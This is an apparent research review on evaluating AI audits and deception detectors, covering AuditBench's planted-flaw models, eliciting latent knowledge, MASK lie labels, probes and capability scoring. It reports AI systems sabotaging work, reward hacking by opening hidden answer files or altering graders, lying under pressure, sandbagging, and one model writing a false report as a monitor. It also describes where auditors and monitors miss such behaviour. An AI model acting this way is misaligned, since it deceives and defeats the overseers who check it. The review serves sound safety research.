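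*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind game in which evidence was lost at a later stage, when an automated auditor combined its findings across conversations. The game used three Claude models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and two that were not trained to sabotage. The auditor almost always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but its overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because the other models also misbehaved in various ways. A human who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. Coin flips would do that about 3% of the time, so the result is encouraging, but it comes from one human auditor and one game.

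AuditBench's rates therefore measure how well a particular agent uses each tool, and a better agent could change the ranking. Newer tools can also leave less interpretation to the agent. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used nearly 600 models with planted behaviours to train one small set of additional weights that makes such models describe what they have learned. With these weights added, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models (89%) gave at least one correct description. An agent using the weights still had to pick out the correct descriptions from the wrong ones. It succeeded in 59% of auditing runs, against 53% with the next-best tool in the same comparison.

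### Flaws that are not in the answer key

Each AuditBench model has one planted behaviour, and an agent earns a point only for finding it. If the agent finds a different, real flaw but not the planted behaviour, the run counts as a failure.

In AuditBench, an agent that correctly reported one of the models' flaws would at first have been marked wrong, because the flaw was not in the answer key. Sheshadri and colleagues found it when they searched 11,060 of the agents' transcripts for behaviours they had not planted. Some models kept writing after their answer was finished and invented the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all from models trained with KTO. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where on average 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.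 In the worst-affected model, the rate on a targeted test fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

AuditBench also can't measure false alarms on clean models, because every target has a planted behaviour and the agent's instructions include this fact. Treutlein and colleagues included two benign models for this purpose, but one of them wrote a clearly false and misleading report when acting as a monitor. It was benign only in the sense that nobody had trained it to commit sabotage, so an auditor who raised concerns about it would have had some justification.

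Matched controls can show when an apparent discovery is an artefact of the method. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) planted five behaviours and, for each one, trained a control model without it. They then tried ten prompting attacks, such as starting a confession for the model to finish. A judge saw signs of the hidden behaviour about as often in the controls as in the models that had it. Without the controls, some of those responses would have looked like successful detections.

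### Ten guesses and a language-model marker

Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, because one correct guess earns full marks even if the other nine are wrong. An auditor that never talked to the model could submit the same list of common complaints about chatbots every time. If the list included flattery, agreeing with users' mistakes, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment, it would cover four of the 14 behaviours. A marker who accepted those descriptions would give this auditor 4/14, or 29%, not far below the 35.5% that the agent achieved by chatting. Comparisons between tools are less affected, since every tool gets ten guesses. But a developer who received ten guesses about a real model would have to work out which of them, if any, was right.

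A lenient marker would raise the scores further. If the agent truly succeeds in a share *s* of runs, and the marker accepts every correct answer but also a share *f* of the failures, then

reported success = s + (1 − s)f

With s = 0.30 and f = 0.10, the reported rate is 0.37. AuditBench's instructions are meant to prevent this by requiring the marker to reject vague or general observations and the agent to describe each behaviour as narrowly as possible. People could check whether the marker follows its instructions by marking a sample of the same runs themselves.

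Even a careful grader has to decide what counts as finding the planted behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues tested their method on the rebuilt model from the Marks game. With the method's added weights, the model reported 16 of its 52 biases, compared with two without them, but it never reported its aim of pleasing reward models. An auditor relying on those reports would find the 16 biases but miss the objective that connects them.

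### Whether the model acquired the behaviour

An auditor can't be blamed for missing a behaviour that the model never learned. Researchers therefore need to test each model for the planted behaviour themselves, using their knowledge of what should trigger it.

A model that shows the behaviours it was trained on may have learned them as separate habits rather than as part of a hidden objective. When Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the Marks model, they left five biases out of the training examples, though the documents still described them. A model whose objective was to score well with reward models should exploit those biases too. Models trained on pairs of better and worse responses did, but models trained only to imitate high-scoring responses generalised less well. If the researchers had checked only the biases in the training examples, they could have marked an auditor wrong for missing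 an objective that the model did not have.

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 scenarios on each model and found that every model showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. Kane and colleagues applied a stricter standard to 13 smaller versions of the models, based on Qwen3 14B. Before testing, they required each model to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to trigger prompts, and at least 20 percentage points more often than the original Qwen. Seven of the 13 models met this standard.

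The Llama models behind AuditBench's main results are larger and have a different starting point, so the six failures don't show that planting failed in them. A model can also fail this check because the original model already behaves the same way, which is plausible for flattery and deferring to users, two of the behaviours that failed. If ordinary Qwen flatters people as much as the planted version does, that also creates a problem for scoring, because an auditor who compares the two will find no difference and may reasonably leave flattery off the list.

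## How closely planted behaviours resemble ones that arise in training

A model can learn its planted behaviour perfectly and still be a poor test case. The flaws that worry developers would mostly arise by accident, during long training on very varied data, whereas researchers usually plant a behaviour through brief extra training on a single subject. If this extra training leaves traces that ordinary training does not, an auditor can use them to find the behaviour.

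### Traces of narrow training

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of finetuning in 33 models with planted behaviours, such as false beliefs about baking or a love of cats. They ran each model and the original it came from on the openings of 10,000 random web texts, and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few tokens. They then translated this average into words, or added it to the model's activity while it wrote. For a model with false beliefs about cakes, the translated words included "culinary". When they added the average to that model's activity and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote a cake-baking method.

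An agent that had these clues and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think the marks are a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so a model can improve its predictions by always keeping that subject active. When they removed this constant component, the three models they tested got worse at predicting the training data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad chat training left few or no such marks. A tool that relies on these marks may therefore find nothing in a model whose flaw came from broad training.

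Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. Even one part unrelated text to ten parts planted data made a large difference, and with equal parts the agents mostly failed. But one of the three models also learned the false beliefs less well, and a weaker behaviour is harder for any tool to find, so a fair test of the planting method has to keep the strength of the behaviour the same.

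### The same behaviour planted in different ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in two open models with about a billion parameters each: eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

Six of their seven methods gave extra training to a finished model. The training data were conversations showing the quirk, documents describing it, or pairs of responses in which the preferred one had the quirk. The researchers used each kind both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. Training directly on such pairs is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The seventh, integrated DPO, is meant to be more realistic. The researchers repeated a stage of the OLMo model's original training, which used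 378,301 pairs, and put the quirk into fewer than 2.5% of them. This imitates a case in which a developer's ordinary data happen to favour the quirk.

The researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On new prompts, almost all had rates within six percentage points of the integrated version's. This gave 61 models. They then made 96 more by distillation, in which a clean "student" model trains on the responses of a "teacher" that has the quirk.

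The main tool was the activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. The oracle described how the altered model's activity differed from the original's on prompts unrelated to the quirk. An investigator that did not know the quirk then had to name it from those descriptions.

| How the models acquired the quirk | Quirk correctly identified |
|---|---|
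| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average over trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Other tools showed similar gaps. The logit lens, for example, shows which words a model's internal activity makes most likely. For the submarine quirk in OLMo, at the most revealing of three layers, relevant words received 69% of the probability in the model trained only on conversations and 3% in the integrated model. Yet the integrated model mentioned submarines slightly more often, in 80.5% of test responses compared with 75.2% for the conversation-only model.

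The researchers knew exactly which quirk each model had, so the quality of the ground truth was the same throughout, yet the scores varied several-fold. This is strong evidence for one of the rival explanations, that a method's success depends on the test setting. It also weakens tool comparisons that rely on a single planting method. The ranking of planting methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Integrated models were usually among the hardest to read, but the logit lens gave the opposite result for the Italian food quirk.

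Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect once the quirks were equally strong. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, accuracy fell in two, rose in two and changed little in four. Weaker learning may explain part of the effect that Minder and colleagues saw, but probably not all of it, since two of their three models lost much less of the planted beliefs.

These models are small and the quirks harmless, so the percentages may not apply to deception in a large model. A behaviour can also be harder to read without being more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues suspect that distillation hides a quirk because the student learns from the teacher's ordinary-sounding responses and never sees the odd style of the original training data. This makes distilled models useful as difficult tests, but it is still unknown whether accidental flaws are equally hard to read.

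### Damaged models and leaked documents

Planting a behaviour can also change a model in unrelated ways. In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* compared several collections of model organisms, including some from AuditBench, with the original models. Most still did well on a test of general knowledge. But they followed instructions less well, and almost all had less coherent preferences, meaning they chose between options less decisively and consistently.

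Some models also leaked details of their training data. AuditBench's planted documents describe PRISM-4, a fictional AI system built by a fictional laboratory called Nexus. The Arcadia team collected 18,584 completions from smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen, and 15.2% mentioned one of these names. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the model trained to flatter people credited PRISM-4 and its habit of giving personalised praise.

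The team examined 300 of the leaks and judged 41% to be complete non sequiturs. About half of those also stated the hidden behaviour as a documented fact. If the sample is representative, about 3% of all completions revealed the behaviour as a non sequitur, and someone who read 100 random completions would have roughly a 96% chance of seeing at least one. An auditor could not expect such leaks from a model whose flaw had never appeared in a document.

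An AuditBench author replied that the team had trained the Qwen models in a format without reasoning and had hardly used them, since the core results came from Llama models. The training format probably explains why one Qwen model, as the post also reported, used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time. It does not obviously explain why a model would name a fictional laboratory. The 15.2% figure applies only to the Qwen models, but text completion worked on AuditBench's document-trained Llama models, which suggests a related problem there.

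Another reader thought most of the evidence for damage was weak. They argued that a model trained to be poetic will naturally follow precise instructions less well, and that perplexity on web text, one of the post's measures, is a poor way to judge a model trained for chat. But this reader took the drop in preference coherence more seriously and agreed that the planted quirks were more noticeable than they should be for testing audits. The reader and the post disagree more about whether "fried" is a fair description of the models than about audits.

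Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = e^(−average log p)

where p is the probability the model gives to each token in turn. A model that gives every token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. In a comment on the Arcadia post, a team of independent researchers described how an auditor can use this measure to find leaks. The auditor has the suspect model write many completions, then ranks them by how much more surprising they are to a trusted model than to the suspect one. A sentence about PRISM-4 would rank high, because only a model trained on the documents would find it likely.

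For many public model organisms, the top 10 or top 100 completions often included some that revealed the planted behaviour, and some reproduced training examples word for word. On AuditBench, an auditor given these completions identified the behaviour in 73% of cases on average and almost always succeeded on the document-trained models. The researchers who developed the method see this as a problem with the test, because they would not expect a future deceptive model to leak this way.

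Damage to a model's general abilities does not always make a planted behaviour easier to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of the Lottery models and found that the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Across 163 models with planted biases in medical reasoning, racial bias was easier to detect in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but gender bias was harder to detect in models that had kept more of their chat ability. These are correlations, so other differences in training may explain them.

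To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues blended each altered model with its original:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original + q × altered

In one example, a model with q = 0.8 showed its bias about as often as the fully altered model. General abilities and natural-looking reasoning recovered as q fell, but below about 0.8 the bias eventually became too weak. The researchers also advise against routinely mixing in chat data, because it gave the models' written reasoning a recognisable style. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, but for a different problem, which is to remove readable internal traces. The medical models had almost none.

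### What researchers want a model organism for

How much these defects matter depends on the model's purpose. Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* (2026) divides them into worst-case, natural and constructed models. A worst-case model is made as hard as possible for a safety technique to handle. For example, a password-locked model shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password, so researchers can test whether they can bring the ability out without it. Researchers create a natural model by making a plausible change to an ordinary training process, then observe what goes wrong. They create a constructed model by training directly for a property such as scheming, by whatever means work, to learn how a model with that property would behave.

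The Arcadia team distinguishes severity from realism in models with planted flaws. Severity is how strongly and reliably a model shows the flaw where it should. Realism covers whether the flaw could arise in plausible training and whether the finished model otherwise behaves like one a company might release. The team suggests using severe models to test ways of removing a flaw and realistic models to understand it.

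A more severe flaw can be easier to find in an audit. A flaw that appears in every relevant conversation may be hard to train away but easy to notice, so a model that is a worst case for removal can be an easy case for auditing.

Ward counts AuditBench among the worst-case collections. The hope is that a technique that works on a harder problem than the real one will also work on the real one. One commenter called relying on this hope bad security practice and argued that model organisms can show that a failure is possible but never that it is absent. Someone replied to Ward's post that researchers should have good reasons to believe the model is harder. AuditBench's training against confession is one such reason, but the leaked documents are a reason to believe its models are easier, at least for tools that make a model continue text.

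### When an easy case is still informative

An easy test says more when a tool fails it. Suppose a researcher thinks a new tool is equally likely to be good or poor at finding accidental flaws. A good tool would find an easy planted flaw 95% of the time, and a poor one would find it 60% of the time by picking up traces of narrow training. If the tool succeeds, the probability that it is good rises only from 50% to 61%, because

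0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 0.61

If it fails, the probability falls to 11%, since a good tool fails 5% of the time and a poor one 40%.

On a harder test, a good tool might succeed 50% of the time and a poor one 10%. Success would then raise the probability that the tool is good to 83%, while failure would lower it only to 36%. Easy tests are therefore useful for ruling out tools, and hard tests for building confidence in those that pass. This supports Szablewski and colleagues' advice to test each tool on models made in many ways, including distilled models.

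A tool's failure on a planted behaviour counts against the tool only if that behaviour is at least as easy for it to detect as one that arises in training. An AuditBench model trained not to confess may be harder to expose by questioning than a model with an accidental flaw it doesn't tend to hide. The logit lens may also do worse on a damaged model than on an undamaged one.

Szablewski and colleagues tried a sparse autoencoder on 12 of their models, looking for features that were more active than in the original model. Having the original should have made the search easier, because auditors often have no earlier version to compare with. On unrelated prompts, the share of relevant features exceeded the level expected from noise in only one model, at 6.2% against 5.7%. This is evidence against the particular tool they used, but weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders in general, because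 they tested only one ready-made dictionary on small models.

### Flaws that nobody planted for a test

Researchers can avoid the artefacts of planting most directly by studying flaws that arise without it. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, often arises on its own. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models 38 research tasks with ordinary instructions and found 105 cases of it. The rate was 30.5% on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% on tasks that called for one specific piece of software.

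The reference labels came from automatic checks and a model-based evaluator. The checks recorded whether an agent had opened a file of hidden answers, altered the program that graded it or written the answer directly into its code. The evaluator then read the full record and decided whether the agent had cheated. The logs are close to exact ground truth about what an agent did, but deciding whether it counts as cheating can take judgement. For example, every model on one task built its own evaluation and graded itself, and someone still has to decide whether the task allowed that.

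Huang and colleagues discuss this limit for their later experiments, where a panel of language models had to confirm each case. They call the result an "operational reference standard" and say it is not independently validated ground truth. The panel's members usually agreed, but they could miss the same kinds of cases as the reviewers being tested. Suppose there are 100 real cases, the panel confirms 90, and the reviewers catch 85 of those. The measured miss rate is 5 out of 90, or about 6%. If the reviewers also missed the ten unconfirmed cases, the true rate is 15%.

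Researchers who plant behaviours in a model know what is there, so they can count every one an auditor misses. With natural flaws, they can check whatever an auditor reports but can't count what everybody overlooked. They therefore often have to choose between realistic flaws and a complete list of what an auditor should find.

Some test cases fall between planted behaviours and ones that arise in ordinary training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies reward hacking that emerges during training, but in a setting where ground-truth labels show which responses are hacks. The researchers used these labels to simulate monitors that made random errors, then trained models against them. Simulated monitors that were 90% or 70% accurate suppressed hacking and improved performance at least as well as real monitors that were equally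 or more accurate before training. As in the earlier experiments with noisy verifiers, random errors gave the model no pattern to exploit. The researchers needed the labels to separate the effect of how many errors a monitor makes from the effect of their pattern.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, 2026) studies censorship in Qwen3, a family of Chinese language models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly. Established facts provide the labels for whether an answer is false. When asked to classify its own answers, a censored model detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model, which served as the upper bound. The developers trained the censorship for their own purposes, so it was not shaped by choices made for a research test. But because they trained it deliberately,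 it may differ from a flaw that no one intended.

Some models in AuditBench invented the user's next message. This flaw could also serve as a test, because it was accidental, its cause is known, and researchers could check for false alarms on the retrained models. Developers could save faulty versions of their own models for the same purpose. But such a collection would contain only flaws that somebody had found, so tools would probably do better on it than on flaws that nobody has found.

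## Deception and hidden knowledge, where the correct label is disputed

Deception is harder to label than a model inventing the user's next message, which anyone can see by reading the transcript. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes something else, and researchers disagree about when a model believes anything. Even if they agreed, a model may know a fact about the world that people have no way to check.

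### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault watched by a camera. The system's predictor takes the footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted footage they like.

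Some of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a crude version, in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The footage looks perfect, so people approve, and training pushes the system towards helping thieves do this. Yet a predictor that predicts exactly what a tampered camera will show must in some sense have computed that someone will tamper with it.

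The researchers therefore want to train a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They can train it on simple scenes in which people know the answer, but at least two kinds of reporter would do well on these. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the footage would believe.

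| What happens | What a person watching believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Diamond is there | There | There |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Diamond is gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it, and the camera shows a perfect fake | Diamond is there | Gone | There |

The two reporters give different answers only on the last scene, which people would label wrongly. If the training data leave out such scenes, both reporters match every label, so the labels do not determine which one training will produce. If 1% of the training scenes are like the last one, the human simulator still matches every label, but the direct translator matches only 99%.

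Better-informed labellers would help up to a point. A person could tamper with the camera in a way that fools other people, and then label the scene correctly. Such labels would rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that makes the best inference any person could make. That reporter would match the labels and still miss tampering based on physics that nobody understands. Researchers could also favour simple reporters, since the direct translator can reuse the predictor's conclusion while the human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. But if the predictor tracks individual atoms, translating its conclusion may be more complicated than simulating a person.

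These worst-case arguments show that checkable labels cannot guarantee a truthful reporter, but they don't show how often ordinary training would produce one. Experiments that withhold labels, such as those on label-free training, can measure that frequency only for facts that somebody knows.

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to straightforward questions about the world. They leave out questions about whether the AI is "lying" or what it is "trying" to do, so their example always has a right answer, even if nobody can see it.

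### Reflex or strategy

A deception detector is any method that flags a model's deceptive outputs. Many are probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. To test a detector, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that such examples do not yet exist for the most dangerous kind of deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve some goal.

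The correct label for deception is disputed partly because deception does not require a strategy. A stick insect fools predators with the shape of its body and can't do otherwise. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play makes its owner believe something false, but it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to influence what the other players believe.

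As with the dog, it can be unclear whether a language model is deceiving someone or acting on reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything, and the same doubt applies to backdoored models. A test that counts such reflexes as deception could fail a detector that correctly flags only strategic deception.

Experiments can narrow down the explanation. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests the whining is a habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications more critically for some nationalities, after training that rewarded this bias but penalised any mention of nationality. Researchers could tell such a model that nobody is checking its summaries and see whether it starts to mention nationality. One test would rarely be conclusive, because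 changing the prompt may also change the model's beliefs or the role it adopts.

### The MASK secret agent

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduce MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark designed to separate lying from ignorance. For each of 1,500 examples, they ask a model about a fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief. They then give the model a prompt that pressures it to lie, such as a request for a press statement, and label its statement a lie if it contradicts that belief. Among the ten models in their main table, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

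The paper's definition of lying also requires an intention to be believed. Ren and colleagues built that intention into the scenarios but did not check for it in the responses. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a breach that nobody else knows about, the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it snapped to attention, its "posture ramrod straight", and then gave its word that everything was safe.

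MASK labels this a lie because it contradicts the prompt. Smith and colleagues think the model was writing fiction. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that this part of MASK has no neutral belief questions, since the prompt already supplies the facts. The label therefore assumes that the model took the scenario as real. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, most rated MASK's prompts much less plausible than ones from real users. The question itself may have made the models suspicious, so their ratings don't establish what they assumed while answering MASK's prompts.

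Some evidence supports the labels in MASK. Ren and colleagues excluded obvious role-play and silly examples, and they report that models admitted to having lied when asked afterwards. They built MASK to compare how often different models lie, and that comparison can hold even if some labels are wrong. But other researchers have since used it to score detectors on individual responses, where each label matters. In a check of 150 examples, the automatic labels agreed with manual ones 86.4% of the time, but both used the same definition of a lie, so the check did not test that definition.

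Research on human deception has a related difficulty. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (2026) collects 41 datasets of human truths and lies. In 22 of them, experimenters assigned people to lie or tell the truth but could not verify the individual statements.

### Lying or changed belief

Role-play leaves a model's beliefs as they were, but a prompt can also change them. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then called itself Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it stopped once they asked it to stop role-playing. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, a researcher who had recorded Gemini's usual answer as its belief would have labelled an honest mistake as a lie.

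### Scoring falsehoods instead of intent

Smith and colleagues examine five ways around these difficulties and find that all of them help without being sufficient. One is to stop asking about intent and look only for statements that the model believes to be false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, did this with 163,016 labelled transcripts. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

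- the conversation clearly establishes it, for instance in the result of a tool the model has just used;
- the model says it once the researchers remove a pressure to say otherwise;
- the model did well in training that required it to absorb the belief.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' own training data rely on facts in the conversation or facts that any competent model knows. In many examples they take an existing exchange and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" If the first answer was false, "yes" is a lie and "no" is honest. The second label is therefore only as reliable as the first, so the doubts about role-play in MASK may also apply to examples taken from it. They estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, but they measured this against the judgement of Claude Fable 5, which may make some of the same errors.

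The best probe trained on these data had an AUROC of 98.7% at detecting AI agents that were secretly working on a second task, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that used only the agents' actions. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the labels by judging which actions served the hidden task. This is much easier to judge than whether the agent intended to deceive, which may be why a detector can be useful here before people agree on what deception is.

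Even with the change of target, researchers still need to know what a model believes. A model trained to give a wrong answer after a trigger may know the answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

### Labels from written reasoning and trained beliefs

If a model writes in its reasoning that it will mislead the user, few people would dispute that it is being deceptive. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) combined such evidence with fine-tuning. They first surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One model that was supposed to believe its user was female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time on new tasks.

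They then trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. One model reasons that the user is a woman and denies knowing the user's gender, but uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentence into French. On new tasks of this kind, the models acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with another. Even a model that fully held the belief would not reach 100%, because some tasks can be done properly without using it.

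For comparison, Cooney and colleagues also prompted ordinary models to lie about trivia questions that the models answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that were classified correctly.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
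| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage, because the researchers had discarded every response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They acknowledge that this is circular. The test can include only lies that researchers can already detect in some other way, because otherwise they could not prove that the model believes what it denies.

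Smith and colleagues object that a future model may deceive without writing anything down. Labels based on written reasoning would classify that deception as honest. A detector that caught the deception would be marked wrong, while one that only recognised deceptive-sounding language would score well.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their own probes on seven of these models and one they trained themselves. Each model denied a goal it had, which counted as a lie, and goals it did not have, which counted as honest. One of their probes reached a median AUROC of 90.8% across the eight models, whereas the better probes in Cooney and colleagues' tests had reached about 75%. The two tests differ in some details, but the models and the way of labelling lies were largely the same. Much of the earlier failure therefore seems to have come from the detectors and their training data rather than the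 quality of the test labels. A simpler method, comparing how likely each model was to admit or deny having lied, worked about as well as the probe, with a median of 91.3%.

The probe had an AUROC of only 63% on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the label was wrong because the model did not believe it had this goal. The AUROC rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. That fits their explanation, but the example also made the model's denial contradict something in the conversation, which is the kind of lie the probe was trained on. Researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on the detector before they correct a label that conflicts with the detector's output.

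### Cases in the wild and generalisation from simple ones

Another workaround is to study naturally occurring cases, such as the censored Chinese models. To label their answers, Casademunt collected 20 answers per question from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and extracted facts from them. Casademunt then kept the facts that appeared at least three times and had another model check them. The censored models sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they contain the information, but not that they regard it as true when they say the opposite.

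Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same 90 questions and reached an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model. They counted only answers that a judge rated as almost completely truthful or almost completely deceptive. This makes the labels more reliable but excludes the ambiguous answers that a detector would have to classify in practice.

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. When a model that only talks contradicts itself, researchers have no obvious way to tell which statement it believes.

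The remaining option is to train on simple lies and hope that the detector works on serious ones. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a direct check, which trains probes on models instructed to lie and tests them on up to three other kinds of lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception, while Hollinsworth and colleagues found that performance kept rising as they added more varied data. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors may generalise in this way, but object that nobody can confirm it for strategic deception without examples of strategic deception.

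### What a detector can do without settled labels

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The strong hope, which they consider far out of reach, is to support claims about a model's beliefs with at least 95% confidence, for example that it does not believe it has a particular goal. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that detectors will help auditors find trouble, even if the detectors respond to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying specifically. For the weak hope, researchers can score a detector by whether auditors who use it find more planted goals, without having to decide whether any particular sentence was a lie.

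Smith and colleagues suggest testing lie detectors in games where lying helps players win. Two equally good players should each win half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and then wins 60% of games, the detector has helped, even though nobody has labelled any lies. But it might have learned something specific to the game, such as a player's role, so researchers would need to test it on other games.

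### Hidden facts and missing facts

Whether the diamond was stolen is a hidden fact, but someone could open the vault and check. Some questions about belief may have no such fact behind them. Smith and colleagues give the example of a person who says they left their keycard at home. Several descriptions of their belief fit, such as that the keycard is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, and there may be no further fact about which one is correct.

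On their view, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it predicts its behaviour. This suggests that researchers can investigate a disputed label by looking for a situation in which the two interpretations predict different behaviour. If they find one, the correct label existed but was hidden. If they don't, they may not have looked hard enough, or there may be nothing to find.

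The model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves may be such a case. It steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers, with a 2% false-alarm rate, and only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that free users meet a different persona, which in a sense "believes" that it has no hidden goal. If we attribute beliefs to the model as a whole, both sets of denials are lies, and the probe detects 48% of them, assuming equal numbers of each. If we attribute beliefs to each persona, only the denials to business customers are lies, and the same probe outputs give a detection rate of 94%.

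## Dangerous-capability evaluations: exact scores and uncertain conclusions

It is much easier to check whether a model broke into a computer than whether it lied. In many cybersecurity tests, evaluators hide a *flag*, a secret string of text, on the target machine, and a program compares the model's answer with that string, so the score is exact. But evaluators run these tests to learn the most a model could do to help someone cause serious harm, and one test score is only part of the evidence for that.

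A model's score depends on its instructions, its tools, any extra training and the number of attempts. Call each combination a set-up *e*, and the resulting score s(e). The model's ability is the best score that any set-up could bring out:

C = max s(e)

Evaluators can try only some set-ups, so the best score they see is a lower bound on the best score the model could achieve. A success therefore shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may come from a poor set-up or from sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms.

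Repeating a failed test provides only limited evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose evaluators think a model is equally likely to have an ability or to lack it, and there is a 20% chance that their set-up has a defect, such as a missing tool, that makes success impossible. With a sound set-up, a model that has the ability succeeds in half its attempts. One success would prove the ability. One failure would lower its probability from 50% to about 38%, and ten failures would lower it to about 17%. A thousand failures would still leave it at about 17%, because a defect would affect every attempt, so evaluators would have to change the set-up to lower the probability further.

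The credit for a success also belongs to the whole set-up, including any people and software that helped.

### Cybersecurity, where someone can confirm the outcome

An RSA number is the product of two large primes, and a common form of encryption relies on those primes being hard to find. The record for factoring an RSA number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu factored one with 260 digits, or 862 bits, as Cook reported in *New RSA number factored* (2026). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored one with 896 bits. Lu used an AI agent called Devin and Weis used Claude, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

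Anyone can check these results without knowing how the agents worked. The two factors that Weis published in *RSA-896* (2026) end in 919 and 489. The product of those endings is 449,391, which ends in the same three digits as RSA-896. A computer can multiply the full numbers almost instantly.

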